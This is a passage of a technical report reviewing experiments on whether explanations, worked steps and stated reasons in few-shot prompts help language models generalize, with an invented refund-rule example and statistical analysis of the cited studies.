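# Do explanations in the prompt help language models generalize? The in-context evidence

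## What counts as an explanation in a prompt, and how its effect is measured

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. The older way to get a model to do a new task was to train it further, which changes the weights. In-context learning instead adapts the model to a task using only the text in its prompt, and leaves the weights unchanged. The user describes the task, perhaps adds some solved examples, and the model continues the text with an answer.

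*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, popularized putting solved examples in prompts, and most later work uses its terms. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples, a one-shot prompt adds one, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, OpenAI's researchers meant these terms to be neutral about whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognizes one from its training.

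People who write prompts often explain their instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, recommends replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with a sentence explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. Anthropic adds that "Claude is smart enough to generalize from the explanation." This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it can be tested. If it holds, the explanation should raise accuracy, including on cases the prompt's writer never thought of.

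An invented shop with an invented rule shows the parts of such a test. A few-shot prompt for its sales assistant might run:

> Rule: no refund over $200 without a manager's approval. Decide what the assistant should do.
>
> Kettle, $60, customer wants cash back. Decision: go ahead.
>
> Bicycle, $340, customer wants cash back. Decision: ask a manager.
>
> Coat, $250, customer wants cash back. Decision:

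The model's answer is whatever it writes after the last colon. Without the kettle and bicycle examples, the prompt would be zero-shot. The coat is a familiar case because the examples already show cash refunds on either side of the limit. If the customer instead wanted $250 in store credit, that would be an unforeseen case, meaning an input that differs in kind from anything the prompt covered. Neither the rule nor the examples mention store credit.

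### Four kinds of text under one name

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets in which people had explained the right answers, and noted that the field had no settled terminology for explanations. The review found three formats: highlights, which mark the words in the input that support the answer; free text; and structured explanations, such as chains of facts. For prompts, it helps more to sort explanations into four kinds by what they explain.

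| Kind | What it gives | Invented example for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer explanation | why one solved case has the answer it has | "The bicycle cost $340, which is over $200, so the assistant must ask." |
| Worked steps | the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer | "Two lamps at $120 each. 2 × 120 = 240. 240 is more than 200. Ask a manager." |
| Stated reason | the purpose of the rule | "A large payout can wipe out a day's profit, so a second person should check it." |
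| Operational detail | how to apply the rule: scope, exceptions, corner cases | "Use the total on the receipt, tax included. A swap for an item of the same price is not a refund." |

An answer explanation is closest to the everyday sense of the word. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses "explanation" for whatever a person would reply to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" One example in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review pairs the sentences "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and "A white race dog runs around his yard". The answer is that they contradict each other, and the explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard.

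The word "rationale" causes most of the confusion because researchers use it for different things. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), a rationale is a set of worked steps. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the principles behind a social media platform's rules, which are mostly stated reasons, and calls the scope notes and exceptions "details". Other researchers have used "rationale" for highlights, and Wiegreffe and Marasović report an objection to that use because the word implies human-like intent. If one paper finds that "rationales help" and another that "rationales do not help", they may have tested different things.

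These differences matter for generalization. An answer explanation or a set of worked steps is about one solved case, and the model has to work out what carries over to the next. A stated reason and operational detail are about the rule itself. Operational detail is more decisive where it applies. For example, the line "store credit counts as a refund" would settle the $250 credit. But the writer must have foreseen the store credit case to include that line. A stated reason doesn't settle any case outright, but it is relevant to cases nobody listed. So evidence that operational detail raises accuracy is not evidence that stated reasons do, and an experiment with worked steps on arithmetic problems is weak evidence about either.

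The kinds also overlap in real documents. Majumdar and colleagues split Bluesky's moderation policy into labels, rationale and details so they could add each to a prompt separately. Their rationale component contains 88 rules. Besides four general principles, it includes guidelines on protected expression, which tell a moderator what to leave alone. The rationale therefore covers some of how to moderate as well as why.

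### Three routes to a better answer

An explanation could improve a model's answers in at least three ways, and only the first has much to do with understanding the rule.

The first is that the explanation carries information about which rule the prompt's writer intended. Hase and Bansal gave this idea a formal shape. They start from ordinary supervised learning, where a training procedure has inputs *X* with correct labels *Y* and looks for the model parameters *θ* that are most probable given both:

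p(*θ* | *X*, *Y*) ∝ p(*Y* | *X*, *θ*) · p(*θ*)

The first factor on the right measures how well the parameters predict the labels. The second is the prior, the plausibility of those parameters before any data came in. Explanations can enter this expression in three places. If the model must learn to produce the explanation as well as the label, the explanation is a target and joins *Y*. If it makes some parameter settings more plausible than others, it works as a prior. And if the model reads it alongside the question, it is an extra input *Z*, which may be hidden, so that the prediction has to average over its possible values:

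p(*θ* | *X*, *Y*) ∝ ∫ p(*Y* | *Z*, *X*, *θ*) · p(*Z* | *X*) · p(*θ*) d*Z*

An explanation in a prompt is an input in this sense, though Hase and Bansal argue that inputs and priors are hard to separate. Suppose *y* is proportional to *x*₁, with one slope when a switch *x*₂ is off and another when it is on. One can treat *x*₂ as another numerical input or as information about which of two functions to compute, and the predictions can be equally good either way. A sentence about the purpose of a refund limit plays the same role as *x*₂. The model reads it as text, and its effect, if any, is to select among the rules that the refund clause could mean.

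Hase and Bansal conclude from this that an explanation can help only if the model "can better infer relevant latent information" with it than from the input alone. Latent information here means facts or task specifications that the input does not state. They tested this on an artificial task in which each input was a row of 20 integers and the label depended on whether one particular integer appeared more often than another. A code at the start of the row determined which two integers to compare, and the explanation stated what the code meant. With 5,000 training rows and 500 codes, the language model RoBERTa stayed below 65% accuracy without explanations but passed 98% when a search component retrieved explanations from earlier rows. Without explanations, it reached only 87% even with ten times as many rows. The same method produced no significant gain on three existing datasets of human-written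 explanations. Hase and Bansal suggest that one reason may be that the model already knew, or could work out, the information in those explanations. These experiments all involved training, so the figures do not transfer to prompts, but the condition still applies because it concerns what information the explanation adds to what the model already has.

The second route is intermediate computation. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next. If the examples in a prompt contain worked steps, the model tends to write steps of its own before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) popularized this technique. For two lamps at $120 each, a model that first writes "2 × 120 = 240" has the total in its input when it makes the comparison with $200. This can work even if the steps add no information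 about the refund rule.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared prompts whose examples give the explanation before the answer (explain-then-answer) with prompts whose examples give it afterward (answer-then-explain). With answer-then-explain prompts, the model answers before it writes its own explanation, so that explanation cannot affect the answer, though the explanations in the examples still can. If accuracy rises with these prompts, the model's own explanation cannot be the cause.

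By the third route, the explanation signals only the format or the label. It may show the model how long an answer should be or which words the answers use. If every example that ends in "ask a manager" has an explanation beginning "The item cost more than", the model can learn to pair the two phrases without understanding the limit. In the extreme case, the explanation contains the answer. Hase and Bansal warn that free-form human explanations often give the label away, so researchers who supply one for the test question can mistake human labelling for better modelling. Worked steps can also give away the answer, since they usually close with a line such as "The answer is 240". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) removed that line and left the steps intact. In a further test of 500 problems, it kept the correct steps but changed the final line to a wrong number, so the model had to follow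 one or the other.

To tell the routes apart, researchers rely mainly on control explanations, which have a similar length or form but scrambled, irrelevant or wrong content. One prompt in the chain-of-thought experiments had the model write only dots before answering, one for each character in the equation it needed. If the dots had helped as much as the reasoning, the benefit would have come from the extra output before the answer and not from the steps. Another control, from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, replaces the numbers in the worked steps, so that "32 + 42 = 74" becomes "19 + 31 = 50". The reasoning stays coherent but no longer concerns the question.

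### The $250 store credit, worked through

The first route can be put into numbers. The figures below are invented; they describe no measured model.

Suppose a prompt says "no refund over $200 without a manager's approval", and a model's training leads it to assign a prior probability of 0.7 to a narrow reading, which covers only cash refunds, and 0.3 to a broad reading, which covers any payout, including store credit. The shop's owner meant the broad one, so the correct decision on a $250 store credit is to ask a manager. The model follows the more probable reading, and its answer is that the assistant should go ahead.

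The solved cases do not correct it, because the kettle and the bicycle were both cash refunds, and the two readings give the same decision for cash refunds. The examples are equally probable under either reading, so they do not change the odds of the two readings, and neither would ten more cash refunds.

Now the owner adds the stated reason from the table: a large payout can wipe out a day's profit, so a second person should check it. Someone who had only cash in mind might conceivably write this, with a probability of, say, 0.1. Someone who meant every kind of payout would be much more likely to, at 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability and divides by the total:

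P(broad | reason) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The broad reading rises from 0.3 to 0.72, and the model's decision on the store credit becomes correct. Its decisions on cash refunds do not change, because both readings give the same answers for them.

The ratio of 0.6 to 0.1 moved the odds. A reason that fits both readings equally well ("we take our finances seriously") has a ratio of one and changes nothing, even if it is true. A badly chosen reason can move the odds the wrong way. Suppose the owner means every payout but writes that the till rarely holds more than a few hundred dollars in cash. If that sentence is 0.6 likely under the narrow reading and 0.1 under the broad one, the probability of the broad reading falls to 0.03/0.45, or about 0.07, and the model becomes more confident in its mistake. The good reason can also do harm. If the owner had meant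 cash only and was happy to hand out store credit, the model would have started on the right reading at 0.7, and the remark about a day's profit would have moved it to the wrong one. A strong enough prior can also outweigh a good reason. If the model had started at 0.95 for the narrow reading, the profit remark would have raised the broad one only to 0.24.

Several researchers describe in-context learning in these terms. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a model's output as an inference over latent concepts that might lie behind the prompt, an approach that earlier work had argued for in toy domains. According to *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), the balance between prior and evidence comes from training on many tasks, and a user has no direct control over it. The shop's owner cannot look up the 0.7 or set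 it, and can only learn about it by giving the model cases on which the readings disagree.

The calculation also assumes that the model treats the reason as evidence about the rule, and Hase and Bansal found that this can fail. In one variant of their integer task, two pairs of integers always predicted the same label during training, but only one pair determined it. An explanation naming that pair should have shown the model which one to use. But on test rows where the pairs predicted different labels half the time, the trained model scored about 75%, the score for reacting to either pair. It could not interpret the explanation's two extra numbers as an instruction. Hase and Bansal expected larger models to acquire that ability in their initial training.

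Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran what amounts to the refund example on real models in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one set-up, the examples were positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. Each prompt had 16 such examples, and the 1,200 test items were ones where the two readings disagreed, such as a favourable restaurant review. Across all their datasets, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, chose the less obvious reading 30.5% of the time. Adding an answer explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1", raised that by 33.8 points, to about 64%.

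The effect varied widely around this average. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations raised the model's use of a text's genre by around 50 points, but its use of word overlap between the two sentences by only 3. The original GPT-3 used word overlap 19.5 points less when given explanations about it. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations and other changes to the prompt work best where the model has a weak preference or already leans the intended way, as the arithmetic with the 0.95 prior would predict. One reason for caution is that the models are several generations old. Another is that the explanations named the intended feature outright, which is a much stronger hint than a remark about a day's profit.

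### Two measures of an effect

The simplest measure compares accuracy on the same test items with and without the explanation:

Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A positive Δ on familiar cases means the explanation helps with more of the same. It does not show that the model generalizes better, and most few-shot studies test nothing but familiar items. The effect on generalization needs both sorts of case:

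*G* = Δ on unforeseen cases − Δ on familiar cases

Suppose, with invented figures, that stating a reason raises the shop's model from 92% to 94% on cash refunds and from 40% to 65% on other payouts. Then Δ is 2 points on the familiar cases and 25 on the unforeseen ones, so *G* is 23. If the reason had added 10 points to both, *G* would be zero, because the reason would have helped equally on familiar and new cases.

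*G* can mislead when reported alone. An explanation that lowers familiar accuracy by 12 points and leaves unforeseen accuracy unchanged has a *G* of +12, though neither accuracy has improved. If familiar accuracy is already 97%, it can rise by at most 3 points, so almost any gain in unforeseen accuracy looks like generalization. A report of *G* should therefore include both values of Δ and the accuracies used to compute them.

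### What can pass for an effect

Prompt length is the most obvious confounder. An explanation makes a prompt longer, and a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever the added words are about. In Majumdar and colleagues' prompts, the policy text runs to 242 words with labels alone, 1,440 with labels and details, 1,816 with labels and rationale, and 3,014 in full. A difference between the labels-only and rationale versions might come from the principles in the rationale or from the roughly 1,500 extra words about moderation. A control text of equal length would separate the two effects.

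Adding an explanation to a prompt may help, but still less than using the same space for better examples. Si and colleagues compared the two by replacing half of their 16 examples with ones that settled which reading was right. For text-davinci-002, the clearer examples moved the model towards the less obvious reading by 21.1 points, compared with 33.8 for the explanations. For the original GPT-3, the clearer examples moved it by 18.6 points and the explanations by 14.3.

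Few-shot accuracy also varies with which solved examples are in the prompt, so a study that uses only one group of examples can find a gain or a loss by chance. Ye and Durrett drew several groups for each dataset (five for their main model, three for the others) and reported the spread in accuracy. For OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, explain-then-answer prompts raised average accuracy on a set of adversarial reading questions from 49.7% to 52.6%. The standard deviation across groups was 2.6 points without explanations and 6.5 with them, so the 2.9-point gain is hard to tell from chance.

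The size of the test set also limits how small an effect a study can detect. Ye and Durrett used 250 test items per dataset, a common size at the time. If a model gets 60% of 250 items right, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way, before any variation in the examples. Larger test sets help, but small gains can still be undetectable. Hase and Bansal made nine comparisons on existing datasets, with test sets of 2,715 to 15,509 items. Explanations scored higher in seven of them, but none of the nine differences was statistically significant. The largest was 0.63 points, with a margin of error of 0.78. Rare categories reduce the effective sample size further. In the random sample of 1,000 posts that Majumdar and colleagues used, only 2.7% were unsafe, or about 27 posts, so catching or missing one of them changes the detection rate by nearly 4 points.

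*G* has the largest sampling error because it combines four accuracies, each with its own error. If each accuracy is around 60% and is measured on a separate set of 250 items, the margin of error on *G* is about 12 points either way. Testing the same items with and without the explanation narrows this margin, by an amount that depends on how often the two prompts lead to the same answer.

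## Few-shot examples with and without explanations

The simplest experiments on this question measure Δ, the change in accuracy on new items of the same kind from adding explanations to the solved examples. Researchers ran the comparisons below between 2021 and 2023 on models that are now several generations old, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems. The results are still worth studying because the same explanations helped one model and hurt another.

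### Four models, three datasets, two orders

Ye and Durrett tested four models. OPT and the original GPT-3 were trained only to continue text, while InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002 were also trained on instructions and human annotations. Each model answered 250 questions from each of three datasets.

A program generated the synthetic dataset. Each passage has eight short facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The facts form four chains that combine two verbs with two professions, so only one chain answers the question. A model that matched the verb but ignored the profession would have to guess between two people and would score about 50%.

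Questions from Adversarial HotpotQA also take two steps to answer, but the facts are in ordinary prose. For example, to find the birth year of the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press, the model has to combine a paragraph that names Keith Murdoch as the founder with another that gives his birth year. Two decoy paragraphs repeat the sentence about Murdoch with other names and years. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second is true, false or neither, given the first. If the first says that a person in black is bowling, the claim that the person is a girl is "neither".

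The prompts held 16 examples for the synthetic questions, 6 for HotpotQA and 32 for e-SNLI, roughly as many as would fit. The explanations for the synthetic and HotpotQA questions were worked steps, such as finding the founder and then his birth year. For e-SNLI, annotators explained the answers in their own words, for example "not every person is a girl".

Ye and Durrett placed each explanation before the answer in one prompt format and after it in another. On the synthetic questions, an explain-then-answer example starts with "Because Danielle is a student" and ends with "the answer is Mary". The answer-then-explain version starts with "Mary" and then gives the same facts. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

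| Model | Dataset | No explanation | Explain-then-answer | Answer-then-explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Synthetic | 40.5 | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| OPT | HotpotQA | 49.7 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| OPT | e-SNLI | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | Synthetic | 49.5 | 47.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3 | HotpotQA | 49.1 | 54.1 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | e-SNLI | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | Synthetic | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| InstructGPT | HotpotQA | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
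| InstructGPT | e-SNLI | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Synthetic | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | HotpotQA | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | e-SNLI | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Explain-then-answer prompts raised text-davinci-002's scores on all three datasets, with the largest gain in the table on the synthetic questions, from 72.0% to 86.9%. The same prompts lowered OPT's score on those questions by 10.9 points. On e-SNLI, InstructGPT fell from 56.8% to 41.8% when the explanation came before the answer and rose to 59.4% when it came after. Averaged over the twelve rows, explain-then-answer prompts raised scores by 0.6 points over plain ones and answer-then-explain prompts by 0.7, but some individual scores rose or fell by about 15 points.

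On the synthetic questions, text-davinci-002 gained 14.9 points with explain-then-answer prompts and 9.1 points with answer-then-explain prompts. In the second order, the model's own explanation comes too late to affect the answer, so more than half of the 14.9-point gain came from the explanations in the examples alone. The other 5.8 points may come from the model writing out its reasoning before answering, though a difference of that size could also be chance.

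Explain-then-answer prompts had the most consistent effect on HotpotQA, where they raised the scores of all four models by 2.9 to 5.0 points. On e-SNLI, they lowered the scores of the three older models and raised only text-davinci-002's. One possible reason is that a HotpotQA question about, say, a founder's birth year has an intermediate fact that the model can write down and then use. The e-SNLI explanations mostly restate the judgement in other words, so a weaker model that starts with a wrong judgement is likely to repeat it in its answer. Ye and Durrett did not test this account, but they note that the large gains in earlier work came from program-like problems such as integer addition, while earlier researchers had found only mild benefits on question answering closer to their own.

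Ye and Durrett could not explain why text-davinci-002 behaved so differently. OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT, and they hesitated to make scientific claims about its results. The table fits the idea that explanations help once a model is good enough, but the evidence for this comes from one model with an undisclosed training history.

### How many of the gains exceed chance

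InstructGPT's accuracy on the synthetic questions rose from 54.8% to 58.5%, a gain of 3.7 points. At 55% accuracy on 250 items, the standard error (the typical sampling error of the score) is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 250), or about 3.1 points. If the two scores came from separate batches of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points, more than the gain.

The evidence is somewhat better than that, because both prompts were tested on the same questions. If *d* is the share of questions that only one of the two prompts gets right, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*d*/250). This is 3.5 points if *d* is 30% and 2.0 points if it is 10%, but *d* cannot be calculated from the published averages.

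InstructGPT's scores are also averages over five sets of examples. The standard deviation between sets was 3.1 points without explanations and 2.1 with them. If the sets are independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 3.7-point gain is a little over two standard errors. The model answered the same 250 test questions with every set, so averaging over sets cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample of questions. The gain is weak evidence of a small benefit.

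The table contains 24 comparisons of prompts with and without explanations. The difference exceeds two standard errors in only four of them under the stricter test, which ignores the pairing. Two are gains for text-davinci-002 on the synthetic questions. The other two are losses with explain-then-answer prompts, for OPT on the synthetic questions and for InstructGPT on e-SNLI. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 comparisons.

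Ye and Durrett describe the gains of the three older models as small to moderate. For InstructGPT, that description depends on taking the better order for each dataset, which is explanation first on the two question-answering sets and explanation last on e-SNLI. Picking the better of two noisy scores favours explanations even when they have no effect. If each score had an independent error of 3 points, the better order would then appear to help by about 1.7 points on average. To avoid this bias, a user would have to choose the order on one batch of questions and measure the gain on another.

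To make the HotpotQA set hard, Ye and Durrett also ran a plain few-shot prompt with InstructGPT on 1,000 questions and kept 125 that the model got right and 125 that it got wrong. That prompt therefore scores about 50% on the set, whatever it scored on the full thousand. If it had scored 60% there, a second prompt with the same overall accuracy but unrelated mistakes would score about 60% on the balanced set and seem to be 10 points better. The plain score in the table is an average over several sets of examples, so it shares some of this advantage, and the size of the bias is unknown. Some of InstructGPT's 5-point gain may therefore come from how the questions were selected. The other models' gains are less affected, because the set was balanced on InstructGPT's answers.

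### What the models wrote as explanations

Ye and Durrett also checked whether the models' explanations for their own answers were factual, meaning that they agreed with the passage, and consistent, meaning that the answer followed from them. They used a program to check the explanations for the synthetic questions and read those for the other two datasets themselves.

The explanations often supported the model's answer but misstated the passage. For example, when asked who calls a governor, the model answered "Tiffany" and explained that Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas, but the passage says that Nicholas is a musician. With answer-then-explain prompts on the synthetic questions, 95.2% of InstructGPT's explanations supported its answer, but only 51.6% were true to the passage. On HotpotQA, with the explanation first, the figures were 91.2% and 79.6%. Ye and Durrett warn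 that such explanations can persuade a user to accept a wrong answer.

The paper's general conclusion, that models are more often consistent than factual, fits the answer-then-explain prompts better than the others. When the explanation came first on the synthetic questions, three of the four models were more often factual than consistent. OPT is the extreme case, copying true facts from the passage 77.2% of the time but giving an answer that followed from them only 47.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 30.0%. These figures come from a single set of examples. OPT had learned to produce a sentence that looked like the explanations in the prompt without selecting the chain that the question asked about. This is the third route from the previous section, in which a model learns the format of an explanation and little else.

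A false explanation can still be useful, because it tends to accompany a wrong answer. When InstructGPT was prompted to answer the synthetic questions and then explain its answers, the answer and explanation were either both correct or both wrong in 89.6% of cases. Ye and Durrett therefore went through the model's five most probable answers and took the first whose explanation agreed with the passage, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

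No simple program can check whether an e-SNLI explanation is true, so for this dataset they used a rough proxy, the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the first sentence. They trained a small correction model on this score and InstructGPT's own probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5%, compared with 65.4% for a correction that used only the probabilities. These gains are larger than almost any gain from explanations in the prompt, but they come from checking the model's output with outside software, not from the model learning the task better.

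### Explanations attached to good and bad examples

Instructions for human workers often explain mistakes as well as correct answers. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) collects instructions that researchers had written for crowd workers and puts them into a common format covering 61 tasks. In the resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, each task has a definition, cautions, positive examples, and negative examples, which show an output to avoid. Each example comes with a reason, which this report calls an answer explanation. One task is to write a question about how long an event lasts. For the sentence "He spent two hours on his homework", the negative example asks how long he did his homework, and the reason given is that the sentence already contains the answer.

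Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12, with each task's instructions in the prompt. GPT-3 received the same instructions without any fine-tuning. The researchers scored outputs from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's output.

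Mishra and colleagues tested no two formats that differ only in the reasons. In the nearest comparison, BART scored 33 with a short command, the definition and positive examples, and 32 with the full instructions, which add cautions, negative examples and reasons. When they removed the negative examples and their reasons from the full instructions, BART rose from 32 to 35 and GPT-3 from 24 to 44. The reasons may have reduced or increased the harm from the negative examples, but given GPT-3's gain, they clearly did not cancel it. In a survey, however, human annotators called the reasons very helpful for question-answering tasks.

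Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, enlarged the collection to 1,616 tasks and isolated the effect of explanations. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 model separately on each of ten prompt formats and tested on 119 English tasks not seen in training. The model scored 54.3 on ROUGE-L when prompts contained a definition, two positive examples and two negative ones, and 52.6 when every example also had an explanation.

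That comparison changes the training along with the prompt. Wang and colleagues also tested every trained model on every format, which shows the effect of adding explanations to the prompt while the weights stay fixed. The model trained on the format without explanations scored 54.3 when the test prompt had none and 50.2 when it included them. The model trained with explanations scored 52.5 without them and 52.6 with them. Adding explanations to the test prompt lowered the scores of eight of the ten trained models by 0.8 to 4.1 points and raised the other two by 0.1 each.

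Part of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar format, since the one model that had seen explanations in training did no worse when they appeared, though it did no better either. Some explanations also add nothing to the label, so by Hase and Bansal's condition they cannot help. For example, in a sample task that Wang and colleagues showed to crowd workers for feedback, the explanation for a positive example reads "The answer generated is correct with respect to the question and the statement". Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to model size and leave open whether more powerful models would benefit. They also cite Mishra and colleagues as having seen the same effect, although that earlier study did not test the effect of explanations alone.

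### Explanations for legal questions

Explanations seem likely to help with legal questions, because whether a legal statement is correct depends on a rule that can be cited. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Yu, Quartey and Schilder, 2023) uses English translations of Japanese bar exam questions from COLIEE, an annual competition on legal text processing. Each item gives one or more articles of law and a statement, and the model decides whether the statement follows. For example, one article says that a family court must rescind a certain decision at the request of any of several listed people. The statement says that the court may do so without a request, so it does not follow.

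Their direct comparison of labels with and without explanations took place in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) on earlier exam questions with three kinds of target output and tested it on the 81 questions from 2021:

| Training output | Correct out of 81 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "True" or "False" alone | 62 | 76.5% |
| The label, then the sentence of the article most similar to the statement | 58 | 71.6% |
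| An explanation that GPT-3.5 had written | 54 | 66.7% |

Both kinds of explanation did worse than bare labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model-written explanations were sometimes wrong and so taught the model errors. The top and bottom rows differ by eight questions, about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, so the gap is suggestive at most. Automatically choosing the most similar sentence is also a poor substitute for an explanation, because that sentence can show the model where to look but not why the statement fails.

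Their prompt experiments tested the instruction "Let's think step by step", which asks the model for worked steps without showing it any. Adding it lowered text-davinci-002's score on the 2021 questions from 60 correct to 51, but raised text-davinci-003's from 58 to 59. Small changes of wording had effects similar in size to some of these. For example, changing "the hypothesis" to "the following hypothesis" in the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score by two questions.

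Yu and colleagues also tried two sets of eight solved examples. One came from a Japanese exam-preparation site that follows each verdict with a short explanation of the law. They selected the other from the competition's training data by grouping similar questions and taking examples from each group. Each set led to 62 correct answers on the 2021 questions. On the 109 questions from 2022, the competition's examples led to 86 correct answers and the exam site's to 83. The sets differ in source and selection method, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the explanations helped, but it does show that examples chosen for their coverage can match explained ones.

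### An average over familiar items

Every score in this section estimates Δ on familiar cases. Ye and Durrett's 250 synthetic questions come from the same template as the 16 examples above them in the prompt. Wang and colleagues use "unseen tasks" to mean tasks absent from the model's training, but within each prompt the examples and the test item belong to the same task. *G* is therefore unknown for all of these studies, and a Δ near zero is compatible with a large gain or a loss on unforeseen cases.

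A model might learn from the synthetic examples to find the person whose friend has the right job. To test whether the explanations taught it to follow a chain of facts, one could keep the same prompt and ask a question that needs three facts, or one that goes from the person to the job. A model that had learned only the template would fail, whatever its score on the 250 familiar questions. None of these researchers ran such a test. Adversarial tests of language inference have since gone further than e-SNLI's ordinary sentence pairs.

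These studies did not use control explanations, so even text-davinci-002's gain on the synthetic questions, which is well beyond chance, may not come from the content of the explanations. Each effect was measured for one combination of model, task and order of explanation and answer. For other combinations, the studies justify at most testing both orders against a prompt without explanations.

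## Which parts of an explanation matter: controls and corrected mistakes

Control explanations can show which part of an explanation raises or lowers accuracy, because any gain that remains after researchers deliberately damage the content must have another cause. Comparing prompts with and without explanations measures only the combined effect of all the parts.

### Worked steps that do not lead to the answer

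*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* rewrote the valid worked steps for eight arithmetic problems so that they no longer justified the answers. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps add 32 and 42 and subtract 35 to get 39. The invalid steps calculate that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, add 35 to get 45, and then subtract 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get the same answer.

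Harsher controls included shuffled steps, which scramble the order of the numbers and phrases, and irrelevant steps, which are about something else, such as how much Patricia's hair must grow before she can donate some of it.

The table shows percent accuracy on 800 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. PaLM is a Google model, and Flan-PaLM is a version of it with further training on instructions, including arithmetic problems with worked steps.

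| Model | Answers only | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Shuffled steps | Irrelevant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Valid steps raised text-davinci-002's score by 33.1 points and invalid steps raised it by 24.1, so invalid steps kept 73% of the gain. They kept 76% for PaLM, 92% for text-davinci-003 and all of it for Flan-PaLM. The paper's main figure, that invalid steps keep 80 to 90% of the performance, is a share of the total score, which includes the 15.4% that text-davinci-002 reached without any steps.

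The 9-point loss is too large to be noise. Text-davinci-002 solved 196 of the 800 problems with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid steps and 62 with the invalid ones. The standard error of the difference is √196/800, or 1.75 points, so the loss is about five standard errors. The researchers found similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions under both prompts and concluded that a systematic difference between the prompts was unlikely, but the model still made more mistakes with the invalid steps.

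When text-davinci-002 reached a right answer after reading invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound, so it was not copying the examples' faulty reasoning. This fits the second of the three routes to a better answer, in which the model gains from writing out intermediate steps. The examples prompt it to write steps by signaling only a format, which is the third route, and the skill comes from its training. The first route, information about the task, accounts for at most the 27% of the gain that disappeared when the examples were invalid.

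The steps did have to be relevant to the question. With irrelevant steps, text-davinci-002 scored below its answers-only result, and in 15 of 20 outputs that the researchers read, it had reasoned about things not in the question. This control also changed the final answers in the prompt (Leah's 39 became 21), which may explain part of the drop. When the steps were about Patricia's hair but kept the original numbers and the right answer, the score was 32.8%.

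Flan-PaLM is the extreme case in the table. Any worked steps, even irrelevant ones, roughly tripled its score. Google had already trained it on this kind of problem, so the examples only had to prompt it to write out steps.

### Harder tasks and a cipher

Critics objected that such experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, with three worked examples per task. One of their invalid examples includes the step "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018". As before, every example ended with the correct answer.

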